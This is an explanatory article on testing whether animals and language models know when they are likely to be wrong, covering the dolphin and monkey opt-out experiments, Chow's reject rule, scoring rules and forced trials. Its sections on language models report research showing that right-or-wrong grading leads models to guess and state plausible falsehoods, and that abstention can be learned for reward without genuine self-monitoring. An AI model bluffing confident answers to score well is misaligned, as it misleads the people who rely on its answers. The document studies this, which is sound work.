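# Testing whether an animal or a language model knows when it is likely to be wrong, when declining to answer is rewarded

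## What the test is meant to show, and what else could produce the same result

Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking and act on the result. A person uses it when they skip a quiz question because the answer doesn't come to mind, then return to it later. Since the 1990s, comparative psychologists have looked for it in dolphins, monkeys, rats and birds. In their usual test, the animal gets questions of mixed difficulty and can either choose an answer or decline the question. If it declines the questions it would have failed and answers the ones it would have passed, it may be able to tell when it is likely to be wrong. AI researchers now give the same kind of test to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers use "decline" for animals and "abstain" for models, with the same meaning.

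A subject needs some reason to decline, so experimenters generally reward declining in some way. But a subject can learn to decline for the reward without knowing anything about how likely it is to be wrong.

### The dolphin experiment

J. David Smith and colleagues reported the first animal test of this kind in 1995, in *The Uncertain Response in the Bottlenosed Dolphin*. Their dolphin, Natua, heard a tone and had to classify it by choosing a paddle. On half the trials the tone was 2,100 Hz and the correct paddle was "High". On the other half it was between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz and the correct paddle was "Low". Training began with an easy contrast, 2,100 against 1,200 Hz. The experimenters then raised the low tones until Natua was struggling, and kept adjusting them to his performance so that he stayed near the limit of his ability to tell the tones apart. He could skip a trial by choosing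 a third paddle.

A correct answer earned fish, and a wrong one brought a short timeout with no trials. The third paddle earned no fish directly, but it replaced the tone with an easy one, at 1,200 Hz, which Natua could then answer for a fish (Smith, Jackson and Church, *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, 2019).

Natua pressed High for the 2,100 Hz tone and Low for tones well below it. At about 2,080 Hz he pressed the two equally often and his answers were no better than chance. He used the third paddle most in the same region. *Animal Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009) puts the peak in his use of the third paddle 14 Hz below the High tone, about an eighth of a semitone. Human listeners given the same three responses behaved almost identically.

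He also swam to the paddles faster on easy trials, sometimes so fast that his bow wave soaked the electronics. On hard trials he slowed down, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch of the tones rated these behaviours, and their ratings of hesitation rose and fell with pitch much as how often he declined to answer did.

*Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) lists four requirements for demonstrating metacognition in the laboratory: a primary behaviour that can be scored for accuracy, variation in that accuracy, a second behaviour from which monitoring can be inferred, and an explicit check that the second behaviour varies with accuracy. The dolphin Natua meets all four, but Hampton's definition is deliberately broad, and meeting it does not establish what went on inside the animal.

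### Why researchers test behaviour

Psychologists studying metacognition can ask people how sure they are, but animals cannot report their confidence in words. Smith (2003), in *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology*, counted this as a benefit because it forces the experimenter to reduce the task to something behavioural, perceptual and nonverbal. Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, give the same reason for testing their birds with nonverbal tasks.

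Research on human memory had already used an option much like the third paddle. In *Dolphins on the Witness Stand*, Goldsmith and Koriat (2003) compared a condition in which people must answer every question with one in which they may withhold answers they feel unsure of. The answers people give are substantially more accurate when they can withhold others, and they withhold more when accuracy is rewarded more. Goldsmith and Koriat interpreted the dolphin's third response as a similar "don't know".

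A language model, unlike a dolphin, can say that it is unsure, but its training text contains many people expressing doubt, often about the same sorts of question. A model that professes uncertainty about an obscure medieval battle may only be repeating how people write about such battles. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by requiring models to express what they know about themselves through arbitrary and novel responses, for which memorised phrases are little help. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) provides some evidence for the concern about repetition. It found that in existing self-report tasks the right report could often be predicted from the input alone, and that performance fell to near chance once the experimenters broke that connection. It proposes requiring privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states and contain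 information that the input alone could not supply.

Behaviour is only a partial way out, since training can also teach a model when to abstain.

### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error risk | The probability that this subject's answer to this question would be wrong | Natua's was about one half for tones near 2,080 Hz |
| Monitoring | Using information about one's own state to judge error risk | Declining a memory test because the memory is faint |
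| External cue | A feature of the stimulus or question, available to any observer, that predicts difficulty | The pitch of the tone, which a frequency meter could read |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence | Of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right |
| Discrimination | How well confidence or declining separates a subject's correct answers from its errors | Declining nine in ten of the questions one would miss, and one in ten of the rest |
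| Threshold | The level of confidence or response strength below which the subject declines | Answering only when at least 70% sure |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and states 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its stated confidence doesn't help identify the 30 errors. Now suppose it states 99% confidence on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one. Anyone who knew this pattern could identify every error, but the 95% is badly miscalibrated. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), distinguishes these two properties from each other and from response bias, a general tendency to be confident. A dolphin that can decline by pressing a third paddle states no percentages, so its declines provide evidence about its discrimination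 but hardly any about its calibration.

The survey also distinguishes monitoring, which is the subject's judgement of its error risk, from control, which is what the subject does with that judgement. A subject could judge its error risk very well and still answer everything if errors carried no penalty. Failing to decline is therefore weak evidence that a subject cannot monitor.

### Four explanations of one curve

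When Natua's declines are plotted against pitch, they peak at the hardest tones. At least four processes would produce that peak. Comparative psychologists take the lower-level ones seriously because they follow Morgan's Canon, the field's old rule of explaining behaviour by the lowest-level psychological process that can account for it.

An animal could learn to decline in response to particular stimuli. When Natua classified tones near 2,085 Hz, he mostly got timeouts, whereas pressing the third paddle brought an easy tone. He could have learned to press the third paddle at that pitch just as he had learned to press Low at 1,200 Hz. Hampton points out that pitch and difficulty went together throughout the experiment, so the curve can't show which of them he was responding to. The dolphin would only need to recognise a range of tones and remember which response had brought the better result.

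The cue could also come from the animal's own behavior rather than from the loudspeaker. Animals hesitate when they have no ready response, and they tend to be slower on trials they get wrong, so an animal could learn to decline whenever it has been hesitating. On Hampton's account, this hesitation doesn't show that the animal knows it does not know, since it may simply be how an animal behaves when it does not know.

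Smith and colleagues argued in 2019 that the link to pitch was never plausible. They estimate that the declines peaked about a ninth of a semitone from the High tone, with successive tones a minute apart, and they doubt that any known auditory system could hold a separate category of pitch there. They compare the dolphin to someone in the shower who wonders whether the phone is ringing. That person cannot tell ringing from silence, and does not hear a third kind of sound halfway between them. The argument applies only to a link to pitch, because a link to the animal's own slowness would not require such fine hearing.

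A constant tendency to decline could also produce this result. Suppose the subject has the same modest tendency to press the third paddle whatever the tone, while its tendencies to press the other two vary. At 1,200 Hz, pressing Low has often been rewarded, so the tendency to press it is much stronger than the tendency to decline. Near 2,085 Hz, both High and Low have often led to timeouts, so both tendencies are weak and the tendency to decline is stronger than either. The hump in declining appears even though the tendency to decline has not changed. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008), in *The Comparative Study of Metacognition*, used formal models to examine such explanations, including the response-strength model, in which learned tendencies compete and the strongest determines the response. Hampton describes a similar competition in a maze, where a rat that knows where the food is goes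 straight there and so has less occasion to do anything else. The subject needs several response tendencies and some way for the strongest to prevail, but no representation of uncertainty and no special association between hard tones and declining.

The third candidate is the direct use of first-order evidence, that is, evidence about the tone itself rather than about the listener. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of decisions under noise, gives it an exact form. A tone of pitch *s* produces an impression *x* in the animal, and because hearing is noisy *x* differs a little each time, with standard deviation σ. The animal has two cut-offs, *c*₁ and *c*₂. It presses Low if *x* falls below *c*₁, High if *x* falls above *c*₂, and declines in between. If the noise is normal, the chance of declining is

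P(decline) = Φ((*c*₂ − *s*)/σ) − Φ((*c*₁ − *s*)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is largest when *s* lies midway between the cut-offs, and it falls away on both sides. Smith drew the same picture in 2003 for monkeys that saw four images and then judged whether a fifth had been among them. A strong memory trace led to "there", a weak one to "not there", and a middling one to a decline.

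This explanation assumes more about the subject's internal processing than a learned link to pitch does. It requires a graded internal quantity, and it allows the same tone to lead to an answer on one trial and a decline on the next. But the cut-offs are on a scale of pitch or memory strength, so the animal need not treat an intermediate value as a sign that it is likely to err. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports a related view from the philosopher Peter Carruthers and his co-authors, that animals may weigh the risk in the options, or react to a feeling of anxiety, without any awareness of being uncertain. The paper also cites Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it.

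The test is meant to detect monitoring, in which the subject has some signal about its own state, treats that signal as evidence about whether its answer would be wrong, and declines when the risk is too high. This capacity can be fairly modest. Hampton sketches three ways a monkey might assess its memory before a test. It might have only an indicator that a memory is present without access to the content, retrieve the image and judge by how vivid it is, or try to recall the episode in which it saw the image. Monitoring doesn't have to involve conscious reflection either. Subias and colleagues distinguish the ability to form beliefs about one's own beliefs from a simpler kind of metacognition that works through feelings of knowing or doubt.

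The hardest of these distinctions is between monitoring and the direct use of evidence. A monkey that declines because its memory trace is neither strong nor weak is responding to something inside itself, and Smith allowed that one could choose whether or not to call this metacognition. By the definition in the table, it is monitoring only if the monkey uses the state of the trace to judge how likely it is to be wrong. A single curve of how often the monkey declines at each level of difficulty cannot show whether it does this.

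### What a reward for declining can build

Rewards and penalties can teach a subject to decline on particular stimuli, or make it more inclined to decline on every trial, even if it doesn't monitor its own uncertainty. If errors on certain stimuli bring a penalty and declining avoids it, the subject will learn to decline on those stimuli through ordinary learning. If declining earns a reward on any trial, the subject will have some tendency to decline on all of them, and this will be most visible where its tendency to give other responses is weak.

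Many animal experiments have directly rewarded declining. In Hampton's 2001 memory experiment, for instance, monkeys that declined a test received a guaranteed food, though one they liked less than the prize for a correct answer. Smith and colleagues objected in 2009 that such a reward makes declining attractive apart from any role it plays in metacognition. The dolphin experiment did not directly reward declining, but this only partly avoided the problem. Smith and colleagues granted that a new, easy trial may have been a better outcome for Natua than staying with a hard one.

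A language model rewarded in training for abstaining can likewise learn when to abstain without estimating whether the answer it was about to give is wrong. It can learn to abstain on questions about obscure dates if most of the rewards come from those, or to abstain more often in general if the rewards come across all kinds of questions.

### Useful abstention and what it reveals

An abstention can be useful whatever produced it. When a medical system responds "I don't know" to a question outside its scope, and so sends the case to a clinician, the abstention is useful even if the system only recognised the type of question. Hampton makes the same point about students, noting that a teacher may be content that they spend more time on difficult chapters, whether they go by a chapter's length or by trying to recall what they have read. We can test whether abstaining helps by comparing the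 errors it prevents with the correct answers it gives up, and the result would be the same under any of the four explanations.

Hampton proposes one test of what an abstention reveals, which is whether an outsider could have made the judgement equally well. If a friend wonders whether a psychologist could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, the friend can judge that about as well as the psychologist can. If a colleague asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, she has to try to retrieve it, and nobody else can do that for her. Relying on external cues does not disqualify a subject, however, since people may rely on them too when they judge their own knowledge, as Subias and colleagues note.

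The mechanism makes a practical difference when conditions change. Hampton imagines moving the dolphin's task to a new range, with 3,100 Hz as the high tone and everything from 2,200 to 3,099 Hz as low. A dolphin that had learned to decline at particular pitches would have to find out by trial and error which new tones to decline, while one with a general metacognitive response should decline the hard ones from the start.

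## Setting the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and declining

The payoffs determine which questions a subject should decline, and an experimenter has to work this out before judging whether it declines the right ones. If errors carry no penalty and declining earns nothing, the subject should answer every question, however unsure it is. If declining earns as much as a correct answer, it should decline every question. Between these extremes, declining earns more on average once the risk of error passes a certain level, which the experimenter can calculate in advance.

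### The best policy

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best policy for pattern-recognition systems, which sort inputs into categories and may reject an input instead of sorting it. The reasoning carries over to a dolphin or a chatbot. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs λ points and declining earns *a* points. Let *p* be the probability that the subject's answer would be right, so that its error risk is 1 − *p*. Answering then earns, on average,

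*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)*p* − λ.

Declining earns *a* for certain. Answering is the better choice when (1 + λ)*p* − λ is greater than *a*, which rearranges to

*p* > (*a* + λ)/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the threshold, and this policy is called Chow's rule. When *p* equals the threshold, the two choices have the same expected payoff, so either is optimal (*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, 2021).

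| Correct answer | Error | Declining | Answer only if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| +1 | −4.5 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 6 pellets | 0 | 3 pellets | 0.50 |

In the first row, λ is 1 and *a* is 0, so the threshold is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 0.50. Some developers use this schedule to train language models to abstain, and Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, derive the same threshold from the average value of an attempt, 2*p* − 1. The second row adds half a point for declining, which raises the threshold to 1.5/2, or 0.75. The third row gives nothing for declining but subtracts 4.5 points for an error, so the threshold is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use this case as an example in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

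The fourth row comes from an experiment with rats. Answering earns 6*p* pellets on average and declining earns 3, so the rat should answer when *p* is above 0.50. These payoffs are equivalent to those in the first row, because subtracting three pellets from every outcome and dividing by three gives +1, −1 and 0. Shifting or rescaling all the payoffs together never changes the best policy, so an experimenter can reach the same threshold by punishing errors or by rewarding declines.

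When there are only two possible answers, a rat on the pellet schedule never gains, on average, by declining. It would be right half the time by guessing blindly, and if it thought its answer was probably wrong it could switch to the other one, so its *p* never needs to fall below 0.50. At best, declining breaks even, on stimuli the rat cannot tell apart at all. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, state that with two categories, if the penalty is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error, the penalty for declining should be below 0.5, the average for a random guess, whereas on the same scale the pellet schedule's penalty for declining is exactly 0.5.

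When a subject follows Chow's rule, the experimenter learns from each decision only whether the subject's confidence was above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the subject answers both when *p* is 0.88 and when it is 0.96. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that a system can follow the rule without estimating *p* precisely.

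Chow's rule assumes that the subject knows the true *p*, but real subjects and machines have only estimates. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and an overconfident subject estimates its chance of being right at 0.85 when it is really 0.65. It answers, and on the second schedule in the table it earns 0.3 on average instead of the 0.5 it would have earned by declining. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore advise against applying Chow's formula to estimated probabilities, and recommend choosing the cut-off from the hits and false alarms that the estimates produce on real data. An animal can also learn a good policy from the results of its choices, without estimating *p* at all.

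### Learning what to decline from average payoffs

Imagine a learner that hears four tones and keeps one number for each, a running average of what answering that tone has earned. After every answer it nudges the number towards the payoff it has just received:

*V* ← *V* + η(*r* − *V*),

where *V* is the stored average, *r* is the payoff and η is a small step, such as 0.05. It keeps another average for declining. When a tone plays, it makes whichever response has the higher average, apart from an occasional try at the other one to keep the numbers up to date. The table gives invented accuracies for a schedule of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and +0.5 for declining.

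| Tone | Accuracy when answering | Average payoff from answering | Payoff from declining | Learned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | +0.90 | +0.50 | Answer |
| B | 85% | +0.70 | +0.50 | Answer |
| C | 65% | +0.30 | +0.50 | Decline |
| D | 50% | 0.00 | +0.50 | Decline |

The learner ends up answering the tones on which its accuracy is above 75% and declining the others, as Chow's rule prescribes. This happens because the stored average for answering a tone settles near (1 + λ)*p* − λ, the left-hand side of Chow's comparison, and the stored average for declining settles at *a*. The learner makes the comparison without ever calculating *p*. This is the learned link to particular stimuli that could explain the dolphin's declines.

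The learner cannot treat two presentations of the same tone differently. Suppose the subject hears tone C clearly on a third of its trials and is then right 95% of the time, while on the other two thirds it is distracted and guesses. Its overall accuracy is still 65%. A subject that monitored how well it had heard the tone would answer on the clear trials, earning an average of 0.9, and decline the rest, earning 0.5. That averages about 0.63 a trial, compared with 0.50 for the learner that always declines tone C. If every presentation of tone C were equally hard, monitoring would earn the subject nothing extra.

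### Risk, taste and the threshold

Chow's rule uses the number of pellets or points, but an animal's choice depends on how much it wants them. Suppose a cautious rat's satisfaction grows with the square root of the number of pellets. Three pellets are then worth 1.73 to it and six are worth 2.45, so its threshold is 1.73/2.45, or about 0.71. This rat does have a reason to decline the hardest stimuli on the six-and-three schedule. For a gambling rat whose satisfaction grows with the square of the number, the threshold is 9/36, or 0.25. If both rats can tell that they are 60% likely to be right, the cautious rat declines and the gambling rat answers.

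When the two rewards are different foods, the animal's taste also affects when it should decline. Hampton's monkeys, for example, got a guaranteed but less-liked food for declining. Leaving aside any penalty for errors, a monkey that values this food at 40% of the preferred one should decline when its chance of success is below 40%. If it values the food at 80%, that threshold rises to 80%. These values may also change during a session as the animal fills up or tires of one of the foods. Any timeout after an error gives the animal another reason to decline.

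One subject may therefore decline more often than another without being more doubtful. This complicates comparisons between species. Capuchin monkeys often fail tests of metacognition that other primates pass, though they fail less often when the test doesn't rely on declining. Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, mentions the capuchins' greater tolerance for risk as one possible reason. If so, a capuchin might judge its chances accurately and still choose to answer rather than decline.

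### When monitoring is worth its cost

Watson also built an evolutionary model of the choice between declining and attempting a task. The payoff is 1 for declining, *R* for succeeding and 0 for failing, with *R* set at 1.5, 2, 3 or 4, so the best threshold for attempting the task is a 1/*R* chance of success. Each simulated animal makes 100 such choices in its lifetime. Its true chance of success varies from one choice to the next around an average of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, widely in some simulations and very little in others.

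Two inherited traits determine what the animal does. Metacognition, *M*, runs from 0 to 1 and controls how accurately the animal judges its chance of success. Its judgement is the true chance plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 − *M*. Bias, *B*, runs from −1 to 1, and the animal adds it to its judgement on every task. It attempts the task if the sum, multiplied by *R*, is greater than 1. A positive bias therefore acts much like a preference for risk, because it lowers the judged chance at which the animal will try. At the end of its life, the animal loses points for its metacognition (between 5 and 20, multiplied by *M*) and reproduces in proportion to the points it has left. Small mutations alter both traits in its offspring.

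Metacognition generally did not evolve where the chance of success was nearly constant. A fixed bias was enough, towards attempting the task when it was easy and away from it when it was moderate or hard. Metacognition spread, usually with a bias near zero, when the chance of success varied widely around an average of 0.5 and the reward was 2. It spread even more strongly when the task was hard, with an average chance of 0.25, but the reward was 3 or 4. With a reward of 4, it evolved at almost every setting, including those with the highest costs. An animal that always attempted such a task would waste most of its efforts, and one that never did would miss the occasions when the reward was unusually easy to get. Watson's speculative example is an omnivore that can eat plants or hunt more valuable but elusive prey.

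If the average chance of success is 0.5 and the reward is 2, an animal earns roughly 100 points in a lifetime whether it always attempts the task or always opts out. With perfect judgement, it would earn about 132 points when the chance of success varies most in the model. That gain of about 32 points exceeds even the largest deduction for using judgement, which is 20. When the chance varies least, the animal would earn about 109 points, and the gain of about 9 exceeds only the smaller deductions.

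Watson was surprised that when the task was easy and rewarding, moderate metacognition evolved together with a positive bias, even though the bias partly overrides the metacognitive judgement. In further simulations that held metacognition at fixed levels and let only the bias evolve, the average payoff was roughly the same at every level. Selection was barely acting on metacognition under those conditions, so its presence was little evidence that it was useful. Watson suggests that capuchins' mixed record might come from similar conditions.

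The lesson for test design is to vary the error risk and keep the average chance of success near the threshold. Otherwise a general tendency to answer or decline will earn nearly as much as monitoring. Watson acknowledges that the model assumes opting out can be a valid measure of metacognition. Watson adds that the results would probably be the same if the animals estimated the task's reward instead of their own chance of success, as the learner with the four tones does, though this would be less clearly metacognition.

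### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. In the terms of Chow's rule, λ and *a* are both zero, so the threshold is zero and a model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring helps explain why models still state plausible falsehoods after training meant to stop them. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. The student does best to bluff with a specific date, such as "September 30", because a vaguer answer would earn nothing. Outside school, people learn the value of admitting doubt, but developers still choose between models by their scores on such tests.

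Kalai and his co-authors compare two models that differ only in what they do when unsure. One abstains and never states a falsehood, while the other guesses. The guesser scores higher on right-or-wrong grading because some of its guesses are right and abstentions earn zero. They looked at ten influential benchmarks, including the coding test SWE-bench and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests out of 10, but even there "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, less than the 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors. They argue that adding a few separate tests for hallucination would not help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

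Kalai and colleagues propose adding an error penalty to existing tests and stating it in the question. To reward only answers with a probability of being right above *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*), which is Chow's formula rearranged. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 needs 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the middle case, which the later version corrects.) The question should state the penalty because the best level of caution depends on it, and a model told the penalty can adjust its caution to do well at each one. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it abstains exactly when its chance of being right is below the stated threshold. An examiner can check for this by comparing accuracy and errors across thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

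Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. When given only the questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model. If each right answer earned one point and each error lost one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56, and a model that always abstained would beat them both with a score of zero. When the researchers told the models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. It gave about 6 more correct answers per 100 questions but also 56 more wrong ones, so most of the answers it added when it stopped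 abstaining were wrong.

A second experiment, run in February 2026, tested a simple way of reducing errors on four leading models of the time. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this lowered every model's score. Grok 4's accuracy, for instance, fell from 49% to 36%. With a stated scheme equivalent to a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the same method raised all four scores, and GPT-5's went from 0.18 to 0.30. Scores also rose slightly with a stated penalty of zero, but there the method was to pick the better of the two answers and never abstain, so abstaining didn't cause that improvement.

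Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have done better by always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign of strong overconfidence, but a model could also score below zero if it judged its chances correctly and failed to apply the stated penalties. They also acknowledge that users seldom state how sure they want a model to be, so a test with stated penalties is somewhat unlike ordinary use.

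These experiments told the model that it would earn partial credit for abstaining. A penalty of λ for wrong answers sets the same threshold for answering as no penalty and a reward of λ/(1 + λ) for abstaining, so telling a model that abstaining earns 75% of the credit is equivalent to telling it that errors lose 3 points. The researchers preferred the reward because it is easier to understand. With a 75% reward, the model should answer if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

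### Paying for an honest probability

A proper scoring rule gives a subject a reason to report its probability of being right, whereas a reward for abstaining only gives it a reason to act on that probability. The subject answers every question and reports a confidence, *c*, between 0 and 1. Its score depends on *c* and on whether the answer was right. The rule is proper if no report scores higher on average than the subject's true probability, and strictly proper if every other report scores lower.

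The Brier score is the best-known example. In the form that Che and colleagues use, the subject earns 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

*p*[1 − (1 − *c*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)².

The reported confidence *c* appears only in the last term, which is zero when *c* equals *p* and lowers the average score otherwise. A subject that is 70% likely to be right earns 0.79 on average if it reports 0.7, 0.75 if it reports 0.5, and 0.70 if it claims to be certain. The squaring is essential because if the score were 1 minus the absolute difference between *Y* and *c*, the same subject would do best to report 1. Each increase in *c* would gain more on the 70% of occasions when the subject was right than it lost on the other 30%.

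Once a model reports its confidence, anyone can choose their own threshold for accepting its answers. With the same model, a clinic might accept only answers with a confidence above 0.9, while a quiz team might accept anything above 0.3. Che and colleagues recommend this arrangement for language models, partly because of the problems that can arise when training rewards abstention directly. They add a separate reward for correct answers. Without it, a model could earn full marks by giving answers it was sure were wrong and reporting zero confidence in them, because the Brier score for an honest report averages 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 both when *p* is 1 and when *p* is 0. Adding one point for each correct answer changes the average to 1 + *p*², which rises with *p*.

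Animals can't state a percentage, though some experiments let them bet more or less on a response. Attitude to risk also distorts reported confidence, since a cautious subject will move its report towards 0.5 to bring its possible scores for a right and a wrong answer closer together.

A proper score does not require monitoring either. A learner that had stored its accuracy for each tone could report 0.65 every time it heard tone C. It would be perfectly calibrated on that tone and would earn about 0.77 a trial. A subject that could tell its clear trials from its guesses would report 0.95 on the clear trials and 0.5 on the guesses, and would earn about 0.82 a trial.

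## Arranging the trials: when to offer the choice to decline, and why some trials are forced

The learner that stores an average payoff for each tone can use that average only after it has heard the tone. An experimenter can therefore narrow down what guides a subject's decision to decline by choosing when it has to decide. Natua, the dolphin, heard the tone and then chose among three paddles offered together. In other experiments, the animal had to accept or decline a test before it appeared, or answer first and then bet on whether the answer was right.

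### The moment of decision

If the subject decides whether to decline while the question is present, it can use any external cue in the question, such as the pitch of a tone or the similarity of two pictures, as well as its own hesitation. Because declining competes directly with answering, the subject may also decline only because it isn't strongly drawn to any answer.

A memory test can hide the difficulty of a trial even in this arrangement. Hampton's 2009 review describes an experiment in which Smith and his co-authors showed two monkeys four random polygons one after another, then a test polygon that might or might not have been among them. The monkeys remembered the first and last polygons better than the middle ones, as people do with lists, and they declined more often when the test polygon came from the middle. Nothing on the screen indicated its position, because the experimenters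 had assigned 101 polygons to the four positions at random.

The monkeys could still have used their own hesitation as a cue to decline. One of them, Baker, declined most often when the polygon had not been in the list, although he was quite accurate on those trials. Hampton suggests looking at his response times. If Baker was slow to reject new polygons, that hesitation could have led him to decline even though he was likely to be right.

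If the subject must choose whether to take the test before it appears, the choice can't be influenced by hesitation on seeing the test or by competition between declining and the possible answers. The test stimuli must stay hidden until the subject has chosen. In a 2008 experiment by Suda-King, subjects decided before the final stage, but the test stimuli were already visible, and Hampton doubts that this counts as judging in advance. Even when the stimuli are hidden, an animal can use other cues, because it has already seen or heard the item it must later remember or classify, and a long wait may indicate that the test will be hard.

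Deciding early also has a drawback, because recognition can be hard to predict. A person may not know whether they would recognise a former neighbour until they see them. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) compares the two timings in six monkeys, with one task that favoured holding an item in mind and another that favoured recognising it as familiar. The monkeys judged their memory accurately both during the delay and at the test, but they did best at the test in the familiarity task. An animal that fails when it must decide in advance may therefore still be able to judge its memory when it sees the test.

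A subject that bets after answering doesn't have to choose between betting and answering. But it could bet low simply because it took a long time to answer.

| When the subject decides | Cues in the stimulus | Hesitation over the test | Competition with answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the test in view | Available, unless the test hides its difficulty | Available | Possible |
| Before the test appears | Only the item already presented and the length of the delay | Not available | Excluded |
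| After answering, as a bet | Available, unless the test hides its difficulty | Available | Excluded |

### What forced trials are for

If an animal declines a test, the experimenter never finds out how it would have done. Forced trials, in which the animal cannot decline, supply that information. They became standard after Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth published a study of pigeons in 1999. *Metacognition in animals* (Crystal and Foote, 2009) sets out the two criteria that the field took from that study. The subject should decline more often as the test gets harder. It should also be more accurate on trials it chose to take than on forced ones, and this difference should grow as the test gets harder.

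An animal can meet the criterion about declining just by learning to associate hard stimuli with declining, so the evidence for metacognition had to come mainly from comparing accuracy. Inman and Shettleworth reasoned that an animal without metacognition would be equally accurate whether or not it had the option to decline. An animal that knows when it doesn't know would decline the tests it was about to fail, but it would have to take such tests on forced trials, so its accuracy would be lower on those trials.

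A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. At one level of difficulty, let *c* be accuracy on chosen trials, *f* accuracy on forced trials and *d* the share of trials that the subject declines when it can. Let *u* be the accuracy it would have had on the trials it declined. If forced trials are otherwise like the rest, they contain both sorts in the same proportions, so

*f* = (1 − *d*)*c* + *du*, and therefore *c* − *f* = *d*(*c* − *u*).

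The left-hand side is the chosen-forced advantage. It is positive only if the subject would have done worse on the trials it declined than on the ones it kept. On very easy tests the subject has hardly any failures to avoid, so the advantage should be close to zero.

In the earlier example, a subject hears tone C clearly on a third of trials and guesses on the rest. It is right on 65% of forced trials. If it declines exactly when it would be guessing, it is right on 95% of chosen trials, an advantage of 30 points. If it instead declines two thirds of trials at random, it is right on 65% of both chosen and forced trials, and it would have no advantage however often it declined at random.

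This works only if the experimenter compares trials of the same difficulty. The learner with four tones answered the two easier ones, A and B, and declined C and D. Across all four tones, its accuracy is about 74% on forced trials and 90% on trials it chose to answer. The gap arises only because the learner avoided the harder tones. On tone A alone, or tone B alone, its forced and chosen accuracy are the same.

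Forced trials must also be the same as the others except that the animal cannot decline. If it knew this from the start, it might pay more or less attention to the item. In the best-known monkey and rat experiments, the animal learned this only at the choice stage, after it had seen or heard the item, so the type of trial could not have affected its attention.

Inman and Shettleworth's results with pigeons were mixed. In one experiment the birds could decline while the test was in view, and Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, recalls that the work as a whole suggested to some readers that pigeons may show signs of metacognition. But Inman and Shettleworth insisted that the choice should come before the test, and when pigeons had to decide in advance they did not show the pattern. Sutton and Shettleworth got similar results in 2008. Pigeons have since shown a chosen-forced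 advantage after long training, even when they chose in advance. But the same birds had earlier declined no more often when there was nothing to remember, which is hard to reconcile with a general ability to judge their own memory.

### Monkeys and the missing picture

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, combined the advance decision with forced trials in a memory test for two monkeys. Each trial began with a clip-art image on a touchscreen. After a delay, the monkey had to pick that image from among distracters. Each day's trials used only four images, so all four soon became familiar and the monkey had to remember which it had seen most recently. Hampton lengthened the delay during training until the monkeys scored between chance and perfection, because a monkey that always or never remembered would have had no variation in its memory to monitor.

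He then introduced the choice at the end of the delay, before the test images appeared. On two thirds of trials the monkeys could accept or decline the test, and on the rest they could only accept. A correct answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. Declining always earned an ordinary primate pellet, which the monkeys liked less than peanuts.

The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. The images changed every day, so the monkeys could not have formed a lasting habit of declining particular pictures. They also could not have used the length of the delay to choose which tests to decline at this stage, because they had trained with a single delay.

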